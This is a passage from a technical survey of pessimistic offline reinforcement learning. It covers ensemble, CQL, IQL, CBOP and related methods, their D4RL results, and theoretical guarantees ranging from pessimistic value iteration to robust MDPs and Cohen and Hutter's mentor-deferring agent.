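Shared and separate targets give different results over several steps. In the DEVOTE example, three steps have independent errors of size 2. A shared target that drops by one standard deviation at every backup lowers the first value by 5.42. With separate targets, the errors partly cancel within each critic, and the critics' estimates have the correct standard deviation of 3.14. If each critic instead repeats the same error at all three steps, nothing cancels and the standard deviation is 5.42, which is also correct.

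The paper's experiments support separate targets. They also show that several less compute-intensive substitutes for an ensemble, which work well in supervised learning, do significantly worse than full ensembles on difficult offline tasks.

### Conservative Q-learning: a penalty without a measure of uncertainty

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 with Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which needs no ensemble to set its penalty. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, writes the term that CQL adds to the usual loss as

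$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Minimising the first part lowers the values of actions that the new policy prefers. The second part raises the values of recorded actions.

For a table of values and a loss of half the squared error, the result has a simple form:

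$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Here $y$ is the ordinary target and $\pi_D(a|s)$ is the share of records for state $s$ in which the action is $a$. Suppose two actions both have a target of 10 and $\alpha$ is 1.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the records | 80% | 20% |
| Share under the new policy | 50% | 50% |
| Learned value | 10.375 | 8.5 |

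The average under the new policy falls from 10 to 9.44. The estimate is therefore conservative for the policy as a whole, but not for every action.

The formula uses only shares, so action B loses 1.5 points whether its 20% comes from ten records or ten million, although with ten million the agent would know its value almost exactly. CQL penalises an action for being rarer in the data than under the new policy, which is often a sign of uncertainty but is not the same thing. An and colleagues therefore see an advantage in ensemble penalties, which depend on the confidence of the predictions.

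### Implicit Q-learning: using only recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never asks for the value of an unseen action, so it has nothing to penalise. It learns a separate value $V(s)$ for each state from the recorded actions alone, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\right|\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\right]$$

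The result is called an expectile. With $\tau = 0.5$ it is the ordinary average, and a higher $\tau$ gives more weight to actions whose value is above $V(s)$. If a state's records contain two actions equally often, one with value 10 and one with value 6, then $V$ is 8 for $\tau = 0.5$, 8.8 for $\tau = 0.7$ and 9.6 for $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action but never exceeds it. The target for $Q$ is $r + \gamma V(s')$.

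The agent learns its policy by imitating recorded actions, weighting each in proportion to $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With $\beta = 1$, the action worth 10 gets about 55 times the weight of the action worth 6.

This prevents the worst errors, but a recorded action can have an inflated value too. If an action appears in the dataset only once, with a lucky reward, IQL treats the resulting estimate like any other, whereas an ensemble trained on resampled data could show that the estimate rests on a single record.

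### CBOP: weighing a learned model against learned values

An agent can also learn a model of the environment from the dataset and use it to simulate what happens next. CBOP, the method by Jeong and colleagues, computes several targets for each recorded step. Each one simulates a different number of steps $h$ with the model and uses the critics for the rest:

$$R_h = \sum_{t=0}^{h}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{h+1}Q(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})$$

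A longer simulation depends less on the critics and more on the model, whose errors accumulate. CBOP trains an ensemble of each. It estimates the mean $\mu_h$ and variance $\sigma_h^2$ of every target from all combinations of models and critics, and combines the targets by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_h\frac{1}{\sigma_h^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\sum_h\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h^2}$$

The final target is the lower bound $\mu - \psi\sigma$, where $\psi$ sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose there are three targets:

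| Simulated steps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Weight | 17% | 67% | 17% |

The posterior mean is 8.17 and its standard deviation is 0.82, so with $\psi = 2$ the agent uses 6.53.

As intended, the weights favored long simulations early in training, when the critics were poor, and shifted to shorter ones as the critics improved. Models that had trained for longer also received more weight. The calculation of $\sigma$ is more doubtful, because it treats the targets as independent observations although they all come from the same models and critics. If ten targets had equal variances and shared the same error, the formula would give about a third of the correct standard deviation, and $\psi$ would have to compensate.

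The lower bound proved essential, as an older method that uses the posterior mean as its target failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of 18 D4RL datasets. CBOP set new records on 11 of the 18, with five seeds each.

Jeong and colleagues also compared predicted values with the true discounted returns on three Hopper datasets. On average, CBOP's predictions were 56 to 172 points too low, and CQL's were 62 to 143 points too low. On two of the three datasets, CBOP underestimated by more than CQL but learned much better policies. As in online learning, the ranking of actions matters more than the accuracy of their values.

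### How these methods scored on D4RL

Most comparisons use nine D4RL datasets, from three simulated robots. For each robot, one dataset comes from a mediocre policy ("medium"), one contains everything that policy experienced while it was learning ("medium-replay"), and one mixes mediocre and expert behavior ("medium-expert"). A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. Upadhyay collected published results:

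| Method | Average over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Imitating the dataset | 50.4 |
| TD3+BC (TD3 plus a penalty for departing from recorded actions) | 76.4 |
| CQL | 78.3 |
| IQL | 81.6 |
| SAC-N | 83.5 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 |
| EDAC | 92.9 |

ReBRAC, which Tarasov and colleagues published in 2023, is a carefully tuned descendant of TD3+BC with normalised layers and other changes to its training. Although it has only two critics, it beat SAC-N by 6 points. It also outscored EDAC on two of the nine datasets. It beat TD3+BC by 13 points, more than most of the gaps between different kinds of penalty, so network design and tuning may explain much of what papers attribute to their penalties. The results of Nauman and colleagues for online learning also support this explanation.

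More than two-thirds of the gap between SAC-N's average and EDAC's comes from one dataset, Hopper medium, where SAC-N scored 40.8 and EDAC scored 101.7. In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, CBOP averaged 96.7 on these nine datasets and EDAC 94.1.

Many scores are now close to or above 100, which leaves little room to distinguish better methods. Later work has therefore often aimed to use less computation or smaller datasets.

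### A cheaper ensemble

The ensemble by Nguyen and colleagues stores most of its weights only once. In each layer, all critics share a matrix $W$, and critic $k$ adds two vectors of its own, $v_k$ and $s_k$:

$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^\top)$$

The symbol $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the matrices. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each critic adds 512. Ten critics therefore need 70,656 weights per layer, compared with 655,360 for ten separate critics. The vectors start with random signs, so the critics differ from the beginning. The rest of the agent resembles SAC-N, except that the actor's objective also includes a bonus for keeping recorded actions likely.

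The agent took 17.8 seconds to train for an epoch of 1,000 steps on Hopper medium. CQL took 32.4 seconds, and PBRL, an ensemble method that also penalises sampled unseen actions, took 103. Averaged over 15 datasets and four seeds, the agent scored 83.6, compared with 74.4 for PBRL and 71.2 for EDAC with ten critics.

The shared network leads EDAC only when EDAC is restricted to ten critics. Jeong and colleagues list scores for full EDAC that average 84.0 on the same 15 datasets, so the shared network matches a full ensemble with much less computation. This conclusion is tentative because Nguyen and colleagues did not train separate critics with the same settings and actor bonus for recorded actions. *Why So Pessimistic?* had found that more efficient substitutes for separate critics performed worse, and the bonus may have compensated for a weaker measure of uncertainty.

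### Epistemic Robust SAC: a worst case for the whole policy

SAC-N takes the minimum over its critics separately for each action, so its worst-case value for a state can be lower than the value under any single critic. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 4, another values them at 4 and 10, and the policy picks each action half the time. The policy is worth 7 under either critic, but SAC-N uses 4 for both actions and therefore values the state at 4.

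Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minima with a set $\mathcal{U}(s')$ of plausible lists of Q-values, one value per action. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal{U}(s')}\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,q(a')$$

If the set contains every combination of values within the critics' ranges, the method is equivalent to SAC-N. If it contains only the critics' own lists and mixtures of them, the state in the example is worth 7. A third option is an ellipsoid around the average list. The worst case is then the policy's mean value minus a multiple of the standard deviation of that value. In the example, the standard deviation is 0 because the two critics' errors cancel.

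The ellipsoid needs only a mean and a covariance, which an epistemic neural network can provide without an ensemble. The table shows results on LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. Each score is an average over datasets from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies, and 100 is the score of the risk-neutral policy.

| | SAC-N | Ellipsoid from an ensemble | Ellipsoid from an epistemic network |
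|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recorded steps | 69 | 97 | 97 |
| 10,000 recorded steps | 93 | 101 | 102 |
| 100,000 recorded steps | 98 | 104 | 106 |
| Seconds per epoch | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The advantage is largest with little data, where the critics disagree most. On CartPole, a simpler balancing task, SAC-N scored 76 with 1,000 steps and the ellipsoids scored 77 to 79, so the size of the gain depends on the task. The version with the epistemic network beat both CQL and IQL in two of five Atari games, but only by 2 points each time, well within the variation between three seeds. The method handles only a finite list of actions. Chenreddy and Delage did not test it on the D4RL robots, so its scores are not comparable with EDAC's.

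### Choosing a safer action for the target

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the action in the target instead of subtracting a penalty from its value. Their method reverses the shift in optimistic actor-critic. It moves the actor's action towards a high lower bound $Q_{LB}$, the critics' mean minus $\beta$ times half their difference:

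$$\mu_p = \mu + \sqrt{2\delta}\,\frac{\nabla_a Q_{LB}(s,\mu)}{\left\|\nabla_a Q_{LB}(s,\mu)\right\|}$$

Here $\mu$ is the actor's action, and $\delta$, which falls from 1 to 0 during training, limits the size of the shift. With $\beta = 1$, which the team used throughout, the lower bound is the smaller of the two critics' estimates.

The shift can lead to actions with more uncertainty, although Zhang and colleagues expect it to lead to actions with less. For example, if the mean rises by 3 per unit of movement and the penalty rises by 1, the lower bound rises by 2, so the shift leads towards more disagreement.

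The method can be added to existing agents. With ten seeds on 17 datasets, it raised the average score of TD3+BC from 50.1 to 73.7. It also raised the average score of Diffusion-QL from 78.8 to 84.0. Diffusion-QL's policy is a generative model that turns noise into actions. Most of TD3+BC's gain came from six mazes and two tasks with a robotic hand, where TD3+BC alone often scored close to zero. On the nine standard datasets, TD3+BC improved only from 75.3 to 78.1, still well below ReBRAC.

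The learned values also became more accurate. On the medium dataset for the robot HalfCheetah, the average gap between predicted and actual returns fell from 133 to 17. More accurate values did not guarantee a better policy, since the score on that dataset dropped from 48.3 to 46.4.

### UNIQ: adjusting the caution to each state

Implicit Q-learning uses the same $\tau$ everywhere. Upadhyay's UNIQ lowers it in states where an ensemble disagrees, which makes the value estimate more cautious there. But the same disagreement can be large in one task and small in another, so UNIQ first has to put it on a common scale. It sets aside a fifth of the data and measures how badly the value estimates violate the Bellman equation on each of these steps:

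$$\left|\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right|$$

It then finds the threshold $\hat q$ that 90% of these errors do not exceed, as in conformal prediction, and divides the disagreement $\sigma(s)$ by it to get $u(s) = \sigma(s)/\hat q$. The expectile is

$$\tau(s) = \tau_{\min} + \frac{\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}}{1+e^{5(u(s)-1)}}$$

With limits of 0.5 and 0.9, a state with $u = 0.5$ gets $\tau = 0.87$, one with $u = 1$ gets 0.7, and one with $u = 2$ gets 0.50, which gives the plain average over the recorded actions. UNIQ also subtracts $\kappa\sigma(s')$ from the value of the next state in its targets.

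The conformal guarantee applies to the Bellman errors and does not show that any state's value is accurate. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a global scale factor rather than a guarantee for each state. Because the errors also include randomness in rewards and transitions, $\hat q$ is larger in a noisy environment, and the agent becomes less cautious for the same amount of disagreement.

UNIQ scored 85.2 on the nine standard datasets, averaged over three seeds, compared with 81.6 for IQL. It outscored IQL on all nine, by 0.1 to 8.1 points, and used 250 megabytes of graphics memory. Upadhyay estimates that EDAC needs ten times as much.

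It is unclear whether the adaptive part caused the improvement. In single-seed tests on four datasets, the full method averaged 59.4. A version with one ensemble member, which has no disagreement to measure and so never adapts, averaged 59.1. The test that removed the calibration also used a stronger penalty, $\kappa = 1$, which may explain why the Hopper medium-replay score fell from 59.3 to 16.1. With that penalty, the calibrated version scored only 13.7.

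### How strong should the penalty be?

Upadhyay's tests show how much depends on $\kappa$:

| $\kappa$ | Hopper medium | Hopper medium-replay | Walker2d medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

The best setting for one Hopper dataset works very badly on the other, although the robot is the same. Each score comes from one seed, but a drop from 58 to 14 is hard to attribute to chance. The number of critics SAC-N needs varies as widely across datasets, and five or fewer were enough on some replay datasets.

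Nguyen and colleagues found an even narrower range when they varied the number of critics on Walker2d medium-expert:

| Critics | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.19 | 92.9 | 112.8 | 23 | 0.4 |
| Average Q-value | $3\times10^{11}$ | 410 | 373 | $-5\times10^{6}$ | $-2\times10^{12}$ |

If the critics were independent, increasing their number from 10 to 15 would raise the penalty only from 1.54 to 1.74 standard deviations, yet adding those five critics was enough to ruin the policy. Excessive pessimism can compound, as overestimation does, because greater disagreement among the critics increases the penalty, which then enters the next round of targets.

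A researcher with a simulator can try several settings and keep the best, but someone with only a dataset can't. The extreme settings are easy to reject because the rewards in the data make values in the billions impossible. But average values of 410 and 373 both look plausible, and there is no way to tell from them that the second policy scores 20 points higher. Choosing the setting with the highest estimated value would favor the weakest penalty, whose values exploded in this case.

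Held-out data does not solve the problem either, because its returns come from the policies that collected the data, not from the new one. Upadhyay reports using such returns to choose $\kappa$ for each task. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of critics by random search between 2 and 20. Their scores reflect a well-chosen penalty, so a user who cannot test policies should expect lower ones. Zhang and colleagues kept $\beta = 1$ and the same initial shift limit for all their tasks, which is closer to what such a user would face.

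## What conservative estimates guarantee and where they fail

In the offline experiments, the best penalty varied so much between datasets that no single setting was safe. For simpler problems, researchers have proved how large a penalty needs to be and how much reward the resulting policy can lose.

### Why the highest average is a poor choice

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi et al., 2026) begins with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays 1 on average and the second pays 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the dataset contains a thousand plays of the first machine and one play of the second. An agent that picks the machine with the higher average payout in the dataset will pick the wrong one about 16% of the time, because the single play of the second machine may pay more than 1, and more plays of the first machine would not help.

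A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty from the average payout of each machine $a$:

$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of machines, $N_a$ is the number of recorded plays of machine $a$, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With $\delta$ at 5%, the penalty is 0.10 after a thousand plays and 3.19 after one. The first machine's lower bound is then about 0.90. For the second machine's lower bound to be higher, its single play would have to pay more than 4.09, which happens in about 2 of every 100,000 datasets.

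*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls the underlying problem spurious correlation. The agent tends to pick an action whose estimate is too high by chance, as with overestimation bias in Q-learning.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the penalty to tasks with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward. At each step $h$ it estimates the exact backup of the next step's values from the data and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$:

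$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \text{estimated backup of } \hat V_{h+1} \text{ at } (s,a) \;-\; \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

It then limits the result to the possible range, from 0 to the number of remaining steps, and picks the action with the highest value. The penalty has to be at least as large as the error of the estimated backup, for all states, actions and steps at once, with high probability. Whenever this holds, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

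$$V^*(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\right]$$

where the expectation follows the path of the best policy, $\pi^*$.

The proof first shows that no estimate exceeds the exact backup of the next step's estimates, because each penalty covers the estimation error. By induction backward from the end of the episode, the estimated value of the first state therefore cannot exceed the learned policy's true value. Second, at each step, the estimate for the best policy's action is below the exact backup by at most $2\Gamma_h$, with at most $\Gamma_h$ from the estimation error and $\Gamma_h$ from the penalty. Any remaining shortfall from the best policy's value comes from the next state's estimate. Adding the $2\Gamma_h$ terms while following the best policy to the end of the episode gives the sum in the bound.

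Suppose that, in a one-step problem, the best action is worth 10, its penalty is 1, and its estimate is 9, the lowest the penalty allows. Its lower bound, the estimate minus the penalty, is 8. The agent picks another action only if that action's lower bound, and therefore its true value, is at least 8. So it loses at most 2, even if the dataset contains almost no information about most of the other actions.

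The agent therefore needs data only along the best policy's path. In a deterministic environment with a table of values, the penalty for an action with $N$ records is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. If the three actions on the best path have 99, 399 and 24 records, these factors are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, and the bound is twice their sum, or 0.70, times the scale of the penalty. A million more records of other actions would not change the bound. The agent can also do much better than the policy that collected the data, if that policy took the good actions often enough for the agent to evaluate them.

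Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in linear problems, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $dH$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their penalty is $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where $\Lambda$ summarises the recorded features. It has the same form as the standard deviation from a belief over a network's last layer.

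The theorem does not provide a valid penalty for a neural network. If the members of an ensemble share a mistake, their disagreement can be smaller than the error, and then the first half of the proof fails. The bound can also be loose because, like summed exploration bonuses, it does not account for independent errors partly canceling.

### LCB-Q and the amount of data it needs

Pessimistic value iteration estimates each backup from all the relevant records. LCB-Q, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needs no model and reads the dataset only once, one step at a time. For the $n$th record of an action it makes the update

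$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a) + \eta_n\left[r + V_{h+1}(s') - b_n\right]$$

with the learning rate $\eta_n = (H+1)/(H+n)$ and a penalty $b_n$ proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/n}$, up to logarithms. The stored value of a state never decreases, and the agent changes its policy there only when a new estimate is at least as high as the old value. Since all the estimates are lower bounds, the highest one so far is the most informative.

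The amount of data a conservative agent needs depends on a coverage coefficient $C^*$. For each step, state and action, we take the probability that the best policy reaches that state and takes that action at that step, and divide it by the same probability for the data-collecting policy. $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. It is 1 if the data come from the best policy, in which case the agent could just imitate them. In a ten-step task where any wrong action leads off the best path for good, $C^*$ is 1.7 if the data-collecting policy picks the right action 95% of the time. If it picks the right action half the time, only one episode in 1,024 follows the best path to the end, and $C^*$ is 1,024.

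Shi and colleagues proved that LCB-Q comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's value after about

$$\frac{H^6\,S\,C^*}{\varepsilon^2}$$

recorded steps, where $S$ is the number of states. The number of actions matters only through logarithms. No algorithm can need fewer than about $H^4SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, so LCB-Q may need up to $H^2$ times too much data, or 100 times for ten steps.

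A second version removes this gap for $\varepsilon$ up to $1/H$. It splits the value of each next state into a reference value and the difference from that reference. It estimates the average reference value from many records, and the difference adds little noise because it is small once learning has progressed.

Chen and colleagues give analogous results for tasks without a fixed end, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ corresponds to $H$. The last column compares the bounds for $\gamma = 0.9$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

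| Method | Records needed | Relative amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with a model and variance-based penalties | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| LCB-Q | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |
| LCB-Q with variance-based penalties, small $\varepsilon$ | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 10 |
| LCB-Q with reference values, very small $\varepsilon$ | $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |

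The first method achieves the best possible rate at every level of accuracy. It can do so even when the dataset is too small to estimate the whole model reliably, because it relies on the model only where there are enough records.

The basic penalty assumes that the next values vary over their whole possible range. A variance-based penalty uses their observed spread, roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the next values}}{N}} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)N}$$

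With $\gamma = 0.9$, values lie between 0 and 10, and the basic penalty after 100 records is about 1. If the next values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance-based penalty is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls the basic version "overly pessimistic" for this reason. The variance in the formula is aleatoric, but dividing it by $N$ gives a measure of uncertainty about the mean.

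### When optimism does just as well

These guarantees are strong only if the data cover the best policy's path. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens without that assumption. It considers a choice among a finite number of slot machines and compares rules that add a multiple of the uncertainty to each machine's average payout, subtract it or ignore it. All of these rules are minimax optimal, meaning that their worst-case loss shrinks at the best possible rate for the given numbers of plays.

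For example, suppose the dataset contains 100 plays of machine A and four of machine B, and payouts have a standard deviation of 1. The average payouts for A and B then have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows how often each rule picks the worse machine when the true mean payouts differ by 0.5.

| Rule | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract one standard error | 4% | 42% |
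| Compare the averages | 16% | 16% |
| Add one standard error | 42% | 4% |

Pessimism helps if the better of two actions is the one with more data, and hurts otherwise. If both cases are equally likely, choosing the action with the higher average observed reward makes the fewest mistakes. The worst case over all problems includes those in which the best action has the fewest records, and a lower bound gives no special protection in those problems.

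Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is best on every problem, since any rule that is optimal in one environment has an arbitrarily larger loss than necessary in some other. They therefore proposed a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the best action's value in each problem. This criterion favors pessimism because it is stricter when the data contain a lot of information about the best action.

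The case for pessimism therefore depends on a belief about where the data came from. A hospital's records probably contain many examples of good treatment because doctors were trying to help, but a log of random actions gives no such reason to trust the most common action.

### Knowing the values without knowing what to do

Even with good coverage, there are different ways to be pessimistic. Suppose an agent has narrowed down the true Q-values to a few candidate functions. One approach takes the function with the lowest value for the starting state and acts as if it were true. Another looks for the policy with the best worst case over all the candidates. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show how much the choice can matter with a single state, two actions and two candidates:

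| | Action x | Action y | Value of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second candidate | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Worst case for the action | 0.49 | 0 | |

The first approach selects the second candidate, because its best achievable value is 0.51 and the first candidate's is 1, and so takes action y. If the first candidate is true, the agent gets 0 instead of 1. The second approach takes action x, whose worst case is 0.49. The agent then loses nothing if the first candidate is true and 0.02 if the second is. A low estimate of the best achievable value therefore does not guarantee a safe decision.

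In a problem with several steps, the second approach is often unavailable because the candidates describe the values of optimal behavior, not what a different policy would earn. Liu and colleagues proved that this can make learning very slow even when the agent has a set of only four functions that contains the true $Q^*$, exact backups never lead outside this set, and the data cover the best policy well.

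In the construction, the agent first chooses between two actions, u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability $0.5$ and leads to room A. The other gives the same reward with slightly higher probability, $0.5+\Delta$, and leads to room B. On the way, the agent passes through one of many intermediate states. Room B has a known action worth 1. Room A has a known action worth 0 and two other actions, one worth 1 and the other worth −2, that never appear in the data.

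An agent that knew everything could earn 1 in either room, so the optimal values of u and v differ only by $\Delta$. But the learner can safely earn 1 only in room B. In room A, it knows that some action is worth 1 but not which one. Choosing the wrong first action therefore reduces its return by about 1, however small $\Delta$ is. In a simple bandit problem, confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ would reduce its return by only $\Delta$.

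The learner can find out which action leads to room B by comparing the payouts of u and v, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records, or about 10,000 when $\Delta = 0.01$. It can also look for an intermediate state that appears in both a record of the first step and a record of the second. Because each record covers a single step rather than a whole episode, finding such a match among $S$ states takes about $\sqrt{S}$ records. With enough intermediate states, both methods are slow. Whole episodes would reveal the answer in this small version, but Liu and colleagues constructed a longer version in which even whole episodes do not.

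This result does not contradict the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration. When values are stored in a table, the penalty at each intermediate state stays large until the data contain that state several times, so the bound already depends on the number of states. Researchers had hoped that using a small set of candidate functions would remove this dependence.

Learning becomes feasible under further conditions, such as a large gap between the best and second-best actions. Liu and colleagues also propose a decision rule that compares policies across every environment consistent with the candidates. It discounts environments whose best policies would expose a mismatch with the candidate functions. The rule can choose a third action that is slightly worse than the best one under every candidate but never bad. Finding such a policy is a difficult optimisation problem in general, so the result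 mainly shows what is achievable with the data.

### A guarantee for Conservative Q-learning

The same paper contains the first analysis of Conservative Q-learning with general function classes instead of tables. In the version they study, the agent minimises the CQL penalty plus $\lambda$ times the squared Bellman error, so a larger $\lambda$ means less pessimism. It also pays a cost, with weight $\alpha$, for departing from a reference policy. With high probability, the loss is at most a constant times

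$$\frac{H^4}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{\lambda H^2 L}{n} + \frac{H\,C}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $C$ measures coverage of the best policy, and $L$ is the logarithm of the size of the function classes divided by the accepted failure probability.

If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the second term does not shrink with more data. If $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, both terms shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times the data halves the bound. This fits the earlier observation that CQL's correction depends on how common an action is in the dataset, not on the number of records. The designer therefore has to weaken the penalty as the dataset grows.

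The theorem assumes that the function class contains the true optimal values, that a second known class contains the exact backup of every function in the first, and that the data distribution follows the environment's transitions from one step to the next. The loss also includes a penalty for departing from the reference policy. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the bound becomes useless. With ten steps and the best choice of $\lambda$, the factor that depends only on $H$ is above 300,000, so the bound shows how the loss scales but is too loose to guarantee a particular robot's performance.

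### Sets of environments

Instead of lowering individual values, an agent can keep a set of environments that it considers possible and plan for the worst one. Robust Markov decision processes, which Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed in 2005, do this with a modified Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is a set of possible transition probabilities. Unlike a Bayesian posterior, such a set does not state how likely each possibility is.

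The agent's choice depends on the width of the set. Suppose crossing a road earns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a detour always earns 6. The agent has succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts. If the set covers success rates from 72% to 88%, roughly a 95% confidence interval, the worst case for crossing is 7.2 and the agent crosses. If the designer sets the range at 50% to 100%, the worst case is 5, and the agent takes the detour although crossing earns about 8 on average. If that range never changes, the agent will keep choosing the detour even after more successful crossings.

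A set can also be too wide because it combines possibilities that cannot occur together. The equation above assumes that the worst case can be chosen separately for every state and action, which is called rectangularity. Suppose a robot walks east and then back west on a windy day. Each leg earns 8 with the wind behind the robot and 2 against it. If the wind keeps the same direction all day, the trip earns 10 whether it blows east or west. A rectangular set also allows the wind to turn between the legs and blow against the robot on both. The worst case is then 4, so the robot would stay at home if that earned 6.

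Using a lower limit for every step is also too pessimistic when the errors are independent. If a route has ten crossings, each with 80 successes in 100 attempts, the estimated chance of passing all of them is 10.7%. Using the lower limit of 72% for every crossing reduces this to 3.7%. But ten independent estimates are unlikely to all be this far off in the same direction, and a 95% interval for the whole route starts at about 8%.

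*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2019) adapts the uncertainty set to new observations. It builds the set from a posterior over transition probabilities and derives an uncertainty robust Bellman equation, which extends the uncertainty Bellman equation to worst-case Q-values. The agent uses the resulting variance to explore, and so collects the data needed to adjust the set. In the experiments, this agent was less cautious than agents with fixed sets and adapted faster when the environment changed, while remaining robust to model errors. A fixed set can still be the right choice if it represents changes that may happen after training, since past data cannot rule those out.

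Dropping rectangularity makes planning harder, for reasons found in research on imprecise probabilities, which represents beliefs by sets of distributions. *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain* (De Cooman and Troffaes, 2005) examines which decision criteria allow planning backward one step at a time. A Bellman-like equation can find the plans that no other plan beats under every distribution in the set. It does not always find the plan with the best worst case, because the distribution that is worst for the remaining steps may differ from the one that is worst for the whole plan, as in the robot example, where the worst wind for the second leg is the best wind for the first.

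### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to an agent that still acts in its environment and could cause irreversible harm. The agent has a Bayesian belief over a countable list of world models. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then looks for the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

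| Model | Posterior | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5% | 0 | 0.4 |

With $\beta = 0.8$, the agent considers the first two models and picks the bold plan, whose worst case is 0.8. With $\beta = 0.9$, it also considers the third model and picks the cautious plan, whose worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the bold plan. In both cases, the bold plan has the higher posterior average, 0.75 compared with 0.58.

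An agent this cautious might never try anything new, so it can hand control to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. It estimates the mentor's value by sampling a world model and a mentor policy from its beliefs. If this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent hands over control. It then learns from what happens under the mentor's control, so it does not have to explore dangerous actions itself.

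Cohen and Hutter proved two main results, both assuming that the true environment is on the agent's list. First, with a sufficiently high $\beta$, the agent's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Second, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a sufficiently pessimistic agent does not itself cause the first event of a given kind. The designers don't have to specify the event in advance.

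The second result also assumes that the list contains a variant of the true environment that is identical until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Before the event, both fit the data equally well, so the variant keeps its probability relative to the true environment. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the variant, any plan that causes the event has a terrible worst case, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

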